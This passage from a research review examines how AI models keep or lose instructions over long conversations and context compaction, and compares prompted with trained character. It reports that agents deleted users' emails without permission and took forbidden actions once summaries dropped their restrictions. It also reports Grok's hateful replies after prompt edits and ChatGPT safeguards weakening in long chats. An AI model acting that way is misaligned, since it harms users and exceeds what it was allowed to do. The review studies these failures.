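| Unedited | 35.4% | 49.3% | 60.7% |
| All followed the rule | 59.3% | 77.5% | 85.4% |

Compliance without any rule was well above zero, partly because ordinary replies rarely contain the forbidden words. Repeating the rule raised compliance by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with stating it once. Whether the model's earlier replies had followed the rule made a much larger difference. Even with the rule in every message, compliance was 54 points lower when those replies had broken it.

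Compliance also fell as the number of replies that broke the rule increased. With the rule in every message, compliance was 75.7% after nine such replies, 53.2% after 24 and 31.4% after 49. In conversations of the same length where the replies followed the rule, it was 91.8%, 92.1% and 85.4%.

This is strong evidence that contrary examples outweigh an instruction, at least in this model. The final question always came with a fresh copy of the rule, so distance can't explain the failures. Length can't explain them either, because the 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens and the model did well in those where the earlier replies followed the rule. Repeating the rule may even have reduced compliance, because each extra copy was followed by another reply that broke it.

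Repetition helped the Gemma models less. After 49 replies that broke the rule, Gemma 2 27B complied in 42.5% of cases when the rule appeared once and in 43.2% when it appeared in every message.

### Recovering from a broken rule

In another experiment, Robinette and colleagues began with a transcript that followed the rule. Five turns before the final question, they inserted one reply that broke it, and the model wrote the replies in between. In 50-turn conversations, this single lapse reduced the share of Gemma 2 27B's final replies that followed style rules from 59.2% to 1.5%.

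The researchers tried several remedies, which they applied whenever the model broke the rule. The table shows average compliance over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Model | No remedy | Repeat the rule | Summarise the conversation and restate the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.4% | 77.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 84.3% | 78.8% |

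Repeating the rule helped all four models, while summarising helped only the Gemma models. The researchers always added the rule after the summary, so these results don't show whether a summary alone would preserve the rule.

They also tested Instruction Guided Attention, which, like split-softmax, increases the instruction's influence inside the model. It calculates attention to the instruction and to the rest of the context separately, then combines the two in a fixed 60 to 40 ratio. This raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 46.4% to 83.1%, an increase of 37 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is the same increase in relative terms. In Gemma 7B, the method lowered compliance to 41.0%, mainly because the model often declined to answer.

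Some drift can be reduced without repeating instructions. When two models talk to each other, each can lose track of which messages are its own. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) relabelled the transcript before every reply so that each model saw its own messages marked as its own and the rest marked as its partner's. This reduced persona drift in all three models tested, and human raters found that the models no longer mirrored their partners.

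### When a summary replaces the conversation

When a program compacts a conversation by replacing older turns with a summary, an instruction in those turns survives only if the summary repeats it or the program keeps the original text elsewhere. The summary therefore acts as a reminder, but its contents depend on the model that writes it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to recreate a computer program from its behaviour. The opening message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary of the conversation omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so once a rule is left out, it is unlikely to return.

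Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These differences could explain part of the apparent build-up if the models that omit the most rules also compact most often and so produce more of the later summaries.

Asking for the rules to be kept is not enough, since the agents lost them even though their instructions for writing a summary included a request for constraints that should persist. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions in OpenAI's Codex CLI, which contain a similar request for "constraints, or user preferences".

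Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build from its files, but a request not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

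*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17% of instructions survived compaction on average. The study mostly tested smaller models and simpler compaction methods, and inserted the instructions into long conversations about other things. Even when the instructions were already part of real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Summaries kept more instructions when the conversation was shorter or the instruction came near the end.

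### What agents do after a rule disappears

Wang and colleagues also asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the compaction summary had omitted the restriction. The agent may have taken the request to continue as permission, which could explain part of the increase.

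In *Governance Decay* (2026), Chen gave seven models rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do what the rules forbade. No model broke a rule while the rule was in its context. After the context was compacted into a very short summary, the models took the forbidden action in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule.

The violations seem to come from the loss of the rule, not the shorter context. In a closer check of 81 trials, the models never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 40% of those it had dropped. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly found violation rates of 0% when the summary kept the limits on the agent's actions and 87% when it left them out.

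Which model writes the summary also matters a lot. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's, though there were only 15 trials of each.

Chen also put the same rules in different places. Compaction didn't increase violations when a rule was in a system message, because the program didn't summarise system messages. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in stored memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The system prompt's advantage in persistence here comes from the software that manages the context, not from the model giving more weight to the system label.

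A program can protect other instructions in the same way, by keeping them out of the summary. The training method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task message and adds each new summary after it. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect the user's restrictions in a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them. When Chen put the rule back after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero.

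Restoring a rule doesn't necessarily correct the rest of the summary. When the user repeated the restriction in the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. At least one summary described the task as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked for suggestions, so the agent's goal conflicted with the restriction.

Compaction can also preserve drift. *ContextEcho* found that persona drift changed by an average of only −0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3 across 169 compactions. A summary can therefore lose the user's instructions while the model keeps its altered style.

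## Written instructions compared with trained character

Summarising a model's context cannot remove a behaviour that training has put in its weights. In several experiments, researchers have given models the same character both by system prompt and by training. Each method does better on some tests, and the training also affects what later prompts can do.

### From a document to a trained behaviour

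The simplest way to give a model a character is to put a constitution in the system prompt. A short persona adds few tokens, but an 84-page document, at 400 words a page, would add about 45,000 tokens to every request.

A second route, context distillation, trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with it. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) traces the method to papers by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. In its simplest form it uses two copies of one model. The teacher has the prompt *c* in its context and the student doesn't. Training adjusts the student to minimise:

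*L* = E[ Σₜ *D*( *P*(· | *x*, *c*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ *Q*(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here *x* is a question, *y* is a reply, *P* gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token, and *Q* gives the student's. *D* measures the difference between *P* and *Q*, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula adds up the differences over the tokens in a reply, and E averages the total over many questions and replies.

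Suppose *c* is "Always reply in French" and *x* is a question about London. The teacher assigns a high probability to a French first word and the student to an English one, so training raises the student's probability for the French word. After training on enough questions, the student answers in French without the instruction in its context.

Either copy of the model, the teacher or the student, can write the replies used for training. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes them, so the student gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation the student writes them and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used both methods to train medical and safety system prompts into models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models trained on-policy were consistently more accurate,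 including on tasks unlike the training data.

Developers have to remove the prompt when they train the student model. Otherwise, as *P^2O* (2026) points out, the model may improve only when the prompt is present.

A third route is to use the constitution to produce or judge training data. A model with the constitution in its context can write example replies, or rank pairs of replies by how well they fit it, and developers train on the results. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason explicitly about a written specification. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many texts consistent with a disposition, so that it comes to behave as if their contents were true.

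### What Anthropic and OpenAI do with their documents

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a new constitution for its Claude models that lists several of those models as authors. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that the constitution is 84 pages long and names Claude as its primary audience.

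Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, mainly by the third route. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude generates material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations to which the constitution might apply, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic can use all of these to train later models.

Such training can leave the text itself in the weights. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document that wasn't in its system prompt and had apparently been learned in training. But reciting a document is weak evidence that a model follows it, since models can state a rule in their context and then break it.

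OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, outside developers and policymakers. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the exact training method. The document usually describes behaviour the company hopes to achieve within about three months, so a model's training can lag behind the text. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, can't cover every situation, and may generalise in unintended ways.

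OpenAI measured how often its models comply with the Model Spec in test scenarios. The rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise is an artefact, because OpenAI revised the Model Spec after training the older models. The percentages describe finished models, so they can't show how much of the compliance comes from training on the document.

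### Eleven characters, prompted and trained

Laboratories don't publish their full methods, so the most detailed public comparison comes from smaller models. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. Each character had a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

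The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the constitution in its system prompt, while the model being trained answered the same questions without it. Training then favoured the larger model's answers. In the second stage, which the researchers call introspection, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on this text.

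To test how well models kept an assigned character, researchers added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the reply. Models that had the character only in a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the models trained on the character kept it best on average.

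The test partly determines this result by asking the model to drop its role. For a prompted model the character is a role, so a model that drops it is following the user's latest message. A trained model has no other default to return to. The test is therefore good evidence that training changed the default, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to show. It is weaker evidence that a system prompt would fail in a conversation where nobody asks the model to drop its role.

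Two other tests have published figures for each model. In the first, a judge model compared a trained model's reply with a prompted model's and chose the more coherent one. In the second, the untrained model gave the first reply in its ordinary voice, the user asked for more, and the trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, measured how reliably the continuations were in character.

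| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reply more coherent than prompted reply | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| In character after an ordinary reply, first stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after an ordinary reply, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The advantage in coherence is large for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's result is only about one standard error above an even split. Maiya and colleagues think this is because Gemma exaggerates less than the other two when prompted. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the example answers for the first stage of training, so its judgments may have been biased towards replies that resembled its own. The researchers warn that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

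The second test shows that one contrary example doesn't easily dislodge a trained character, but it lasted only two turns and didn't include a prompted character for comparison. An experimenter could test whether a trained character outlasts a prompted one by putting both through the 102-round conversations in which Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw prompted personas fade.

### How far a trained character extends

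Maiya and colleagues also looked for changes beyond the wording of the constitutions. They asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and a judge inferred the choice from the reply. They repeated this with about 150 traits to produce a ranking of the traits for each model. Training raised the traits each constitution described and lowered opposite traits that the constitution didn't mention. After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, so different models had acquired much the same preferences.

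That breadth has limits. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested ten of the same characters in trained models working as agents that called tools and finally sent an email. In ordinary chat, the classifier's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94, close to the original results. For the emails, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. In a follow-up test, the agent set-up accounted for most of the gap and the email format for the rest.

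The agent's long system prompt covered tools and procedures but not character. This persistent context, or the work it described, apparently suppressed much of the character instilled by training. Because the prompt left character out, the experiment can't show whether a prompted character would have persisted better.

Dhoot and colleagues compared prompting and training more directly, because teacher and student were the same model and used the same constitution. The character was moderately risk-averse. It should prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, since the flip is worth about $38 to it, but take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The researchers wrote 12 versions of the constitution and tested each as a system prompt and after on-policy distillation, in two Gemma 4 and two Qwen models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

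All four models readily followed the constitution when it was given as a system prompt. After training, the Gemma models nearly matched their prompted teachers on the main test, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities, while the Qwen models improved much less. The training had used only open-ended situations, so the menu was new to all the trained models.

The ranking changed when the researchers altered the format, for instance by replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely" or by requiring a tool call. The best trained version of each Qwen model then did better than its prompted teacher, choosing correctly in 90% and 95% of cases on average. Picking the best of 12 versions inflates these figures. The trained version of the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every item designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion.

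Training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. For this result, Dhoot and colleagues compared the trained models with unprompted ones, so giving a model the constitution as a system prompt might have had the same effect.

Prompts can have broad side effects. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona. The persona deepened the expert content, but it lowered strict compliance with instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model and led to more unsupported details about the real world. Broad side effects are therefore not unique to training, although these experiments do not measure whether training or prompting has broader effects.

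### Playing a character and defending its beliefs

Another way to measure a character's depth is to challenge its stated beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, either on 300 example answers in character or with the Open Character Training method. They then had the model assert something the figure would have believed, such as that the ether carries light waves, and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

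The model trained on examples defended the false claim in 14.2% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the model with character training. When a later question depended on the claim, they reasoned from it in 34.5% and 70.1% of cases, respectively. A classifier trained to distinguish true from false statements by the model's activations scored the figure's false beliefs on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Their scores rose by 0.05 after training on examples and by 0.12 after character training.

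Training can therefore change a model to very different depths. The model trained on examples gave the right identity in 98.4% of replies, about as often as with a system prompt alone, but it readily abandoned the figure's beliefs. The two training methods also differed in the amount of data and in the model that wrote it, so the constitution may not explain the difference in results. Both trained versions were tested with the persona's system prompt, so the results don't show how either would behave without it.

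### Where prompting does as well or better

Fine-tuning doesn't always improve on a prompt. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on social media posts and dialogues labelled by personality. The trained models played assigned personalities no better than the originals did with prompting alone. The three models used as judges often disagreed, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

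Prompting is most clearly better than training when a character has to change. A developer can edit a system prompt in minutes, use the same weights to give different customers different characters, and move the prompt to a new model. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which builds digital versions of real people, uses system prompts for these reasons and lists the drawbacks of training as cost, poor transfer between personas and possible damage to other abilities. Training doesn't always cause such damage. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, average scores on a test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'.

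The amount of training needed is also hard to predict. The Gemma models changed little until training had covered about two million tokens, then improved sharply, while the Qwen models improved early and then stopped improving. A lecture in the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks ways of changing a model's behaviour by effect and effort, with prompting lowest. The ranking is a reasonable guide to effort but a less certain guide to effect, since the prompted Qwen models beat the trained ones on the main test.

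### When training weakens later prompts

Training a model on one character can also make it harder to prompt into another. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with questions about everyday decisions that had two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model towards one side of six such value differences, then repeated the training towards the other side.

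Models trained on example answers soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt expressed no preference. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. Both effects extended to subjects left out of the training and also appeared, more slowly, when the models answered in their own words.

Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which answer matched a described view. The models failed this recognition test on most of the questions where they had ignored the instruction, so the researchers conclude that the models usually couldn't identify the requested view, rather than identifying it and refusing. Training may instead have taught the models to pick one kind of answer regardless of the question. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer in multiple-choice questions could still argue for it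 in free text, which fits this explanation.

Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost flexibility and mostly preserved the trained default. A model can therefore have a strong default and still follow prompts that contradict it. OpenAI aims for this combination in its Model Spec, which sets defaults that users and developers can override and a smaller set of rules that they can't.

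Training can also make a model more resistant to some prompts than to others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits, then added a persona prompt that encouraged bad medical advice. The model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, a smaller drop than the baseline model's. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice.

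Training can produce a similar trade-off even when it isn't meant to change a model's character. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compared models trained by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, with models trained in other ways. The models trained with these rewards varied less in accuracy across 16 persona prompts, but this training could also make a model less faithful to a persona when the task called for one. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is less conclusive than Dierking and colleagues' experiment.

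### Two copies of a model in conversation

If training gives each model its own default, that default should show when two copies talk to each other with little outside influence. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping had pairs of copies discuss 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and the death penalty. System prompts gave one copy a supporting view and the other an opposing one. The conversations lasted 20 turns, except those with Claude Opus, which lasted ten.

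A separate program converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average embedding, then compared the final replies of different models. To calculate a model's basin separation score, they divided the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies. The score was above 1 for all eight models with published scores, which they take as evidence that each model has its own region of the embedding space.

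However, the score can't be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the average squared distance of the rival's points from the model's centre, plus the model's own spread. Dividing by that spread gives:

basin separation score = (rival's average squared distance from the model's centre ÷ model's own spread) + 1

The first term can't be negative. Two models with identical distributions of endings would score about 2, and only Gemini Flash scored well above that.

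| Model | Basin separation score | Score without the added 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 |

For each of the last four models, the rival was Gemini Flash, whose endings were on average closer to the model's centre than the model's own endings were. The two centres can still differ, because Gemini Flash's endings were tightly grouped.

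A second measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points form distinct groups. Grouping endings by model gave a score of 0.066, which is weak clustering but more than chance would produce. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032. This comparison is weak evidence about the influence of topic, because subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of the differences between topics.

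Ko and Geiping also replaced the supporting and opposing roles with a neutral "discussant" role for both copies. The conversations still separated by model when plotted, so the debate roles alone didn't create the pattern. Some debates were repeated three times and ended similarly. The models still had a system prompt that placed them in an online forum, but it was the same for all of them, so it can't explain the differences between them.

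The content of the replies gives clearer evidence of trained defaults. Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1 for comments about the conversation itself, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. With neutral roles, the models also settled at different levels of support for the statements they discussed. In the debates, the system prompts assigned the speakers opposing views, but agreement between them rose from 0.279 in the early turns to 0.688 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1.

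Embeddings can't show whether these differences are in values, vocabulary or length. They also can't show that training caused the differences, because the models differ in size and design too. The plots may also exaggerate how far the conversations moved. Six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, which suggests that the first point is the shared opening message rather than a reply. If so, two models with different styles would appear to move apart from a common start even if neither changed during the conversation.

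### Prompts within a landscape shaped by training

A possible generalisation from these results is that training shapes a landscape of possible behaviour and prompts move a model around within it. If the landscape is defined as a set of probabilities *p*(*b* | *q*, *c*), part of this is true of any model. The weights determine the probabilities for every possible context *c*, so a prompt can only produce behaviour that the weights already allow. The claim is informative only if it predicts more than this.

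One prediction is that a model will tend to return to its trained default. Evidence from long conversations only partly supports this. Prompted personas faded towards the default during practical tasks, but emotional conversations moved models away from it.

A more useful prediction is that training changes the size of a given prompt's effect. Dierking and colleagues provide the best support, because they changed the training and kept the prompts the same. But their main measure records only which answer is more likely, which can change even if the prompt's effect doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log odds of the opposing answer start at 0 and an instruction adds 8, so the model follows it. If training lowers the starting point to −10, the instruction still adds 8 but brings the log odds only to −2, and the model appears to have stopped responding to it.

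Measuring the log odds with and without the instruction throughout training would separate the two cases. If the gap stayed at 8, training would have moved only the starting point, which would count against the stronger claim. If the gap shrank, training would have weakened the prompt's effect. Recognition training restored the model's flexibility in responding to instructions while its default stayed mostly the same, which suggests that more than the starting point is involved.

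The rest of the landscape is a metaphor. Hills and valleys imply distances and a path between places, but a new system prompt changes all the probabilities at once, and researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. A valley also implies that a model moved away from its usual behaviour will return to it. Ko and Geiping's repeated debates don't test this because they all began from the same kind of opening. An experimenter could test it by replacing several replies in the middle of a conversation with replies in another model's style, then letting the original model continue and measuring whether its own style comes back.

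## Evidence from deployed products

When a company edits the system prompt of a deployed chatbot, it changes the context of every conversation at once. If the chatbot then behaves differently, outsiders often can't rule out a change to the model or the surrounding software, even though the edit is the obvious explanation.

### Grok in 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people mention it on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduce xAI's statements explaining two incidents involving Grok in 2025. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* covers an earlier incident. In their study of users' views, Neumann and colleagues quote from the prompt history that xAI began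 publishing in May.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation | Users discovered it, and xAI blamed an employee |
| 14 May | An unauthorised edit required a specific response on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads |
| By 6 July | New lines called for distrust of the media and allowed "politically incorrect" claims | Users complained of a rightward tilt |
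| 7 July | A code update brought back old instructions | Grok praised Hitler, and xAI disabled its replies after 16 hours |
| 9 July | xAI deleted the line on politically incorrect claims | xAI released a new model, Grok 4, that night |
| 12 July | xAI added a similar line | – |
| 15 July | xAI removed lines about humour and vulgarity, and required "independent analysis" | The new line was meant to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions |

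The May edit seems to show that a narrow instruction can have a very broad effect, since Grok brought up South Africa even when people asked about business software. But xAI didn't disclose the wording. If the instruction was to mention South Africa in every reply, Grok was simply following it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same edit was the cause.

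For the July incident, xAI identified three lines in the old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Neumann and colleagues attribute this incident to "unauthorized changes", but that was xAI's explanation for May. xAI says it found the lines through ablations (removing parts of the instructions and testing what changes). This is the right kind of test, but xAI's statement gives only the conclusions.

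According to xAI, the three lines led Grok to go along with opinions already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Such opinions would often have been in its context, since *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok and found that 79.8% were replies within existing threads. The standing instructions therefore seem to have caused harm partly by increasing the influence of other people's one-off posts.

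### Separating the prompt from the model

Willison at first suspected the lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims in the published prompt. The lines that xAI later blamed had never appeared in it. If xAI's account is correct, even an expert who had read the published prompt picked the wrong text, because the published version was incomplete.

The model's training must also have mattered. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces Musk's related complaint of 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

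Comparing Grok's public replies from early and late July can't separate the effects of prompt changes from those of model changes, because xAI released Grok 4 in between. It is also unclear what xAI changed before 8 July. According to PolitiFact, Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", which could refer to the prompt, the model or both.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a better method. New York Times reporters put xAI's past system prompts into Grok's developer interface (API) and asked it 41 questions from a political survey. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt.

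FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a passage reporting that more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right under the prompt of 11 July. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which makes it the closest thing to a control group.

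This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, provided the model behind the API stayed the same throughout. It can't explain the antisemitic posts, though, because the reporters asked survey questions, whereas xAI's explanation depends on what other people had written in the thread.

### Changes without an announcement

Grok's incidents attracted attention because the replies were extreme. Most changes to a product are harder to notice. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) found one by asking chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration. They asked through both the API and the ordinary websites.

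In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. About two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. xAI documented no change, but on 7 November Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts.

The stable API results suggest that Grok 4 itself hadn't changed, but they don't show that the website's prompt had changed. Later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, rated the claim at 70 in all 20 API runs, and its successor averaged 74.8. The website could have started sending requests to a Fast model, which would also explain ratings of 70 to 75. Scarso and colleagues list such routing among the possible causes and say they don't know which was responsible.

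They found a different kind of gap for Claude Opus 4.1. It refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on the website, but gave a rating of 25 in all 20 attempts through the API. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so an experimenter could add the relevant one to the API requests. If Claude then refused, the system prompt would be enough to explain the gap. If it still gave a rating, the cause would probably be something else in the product.

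A product can also change during a study. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested chatbots daily for 30 days. On day 15, Mistral's chatbot switched to a new system, which users saw mainly as a renamed option. Its comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, and its average score for them fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Without the date of the switch, these changes would have looked like gradual drift. The paper recommends treating the data as coming from two systems.

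### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

OpenAI describes this as parts of the model's safety training degrading. The weights stay fixed, so the training must be having less effect on the replies. The problem therefore isn't limited to written instructions.

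This seems to contradict the 102-round persona conversations, in which models refused more as the conversations went on. But those researchers inserted a harmful question into a finished conversation about other things, whereas a person in distress may approach a dangerous request gradually, with each message making the next seem more ordinary. Both results could be right, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

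OpenAI later reported improvement in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It built a test from long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable. The updated GPT-5 was safer when users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and its safety held up better as the conversations grew longer.

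OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in cases where the danger becomes clear only over time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

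Newer models have improved on OpenAI's own tests, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. Because both tests use deliberately difficult cases, their failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

ChatGPT suggests taking a break during very long sessions. That reminder is for the user and doesn't repeat the model's instructions to it, as researchers have done in tests. Developers could use Anthropic's one-turn system messages to remind the model of its instructions, but the feature's existence doesn't show how widely products use it or how well it works in long chats.

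The May 2026 update includes "safety summaries", which are closer to a reminder for the model. A separate model writes these short notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time when a serious concern arises. The notes supply facts, and the model is trained to respond to those facts with more caution.

With this update, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary matters more than one in an ordinary reply because it could affect later conversations that contain nothing to correct it.

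### Memory and personalisation

Most stored memory serves the more ordinary purpose of adapting replies to the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested its effects in a randomised trial. The 992 people in the analysis talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days.

For one group, the system prompt contained a growing summary of each participant's earlier sessions. For another, it contained a profile from a long survey each participant had completed beforehand. The control group's chatbot had no personal information. The table gives differences from the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where about 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

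| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot seemed personalised | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Willingness to take its advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted after the study | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23 | −0.16 |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it made no detectable difference to how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness grew by 0.19 standard deviations per session across all groups, so repeated use mattered much more than stored information. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, whether or not it had any information about them.

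The early reluctance to take advice can't be an effect of memory, because there was nothing to remember in the first session. But the memory group's system prompt already contained instructions on how to personalise replies, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this difference in the prompts may explain the result. A study that compared only the final outcomes might have attributed the reluctance to the stored information.

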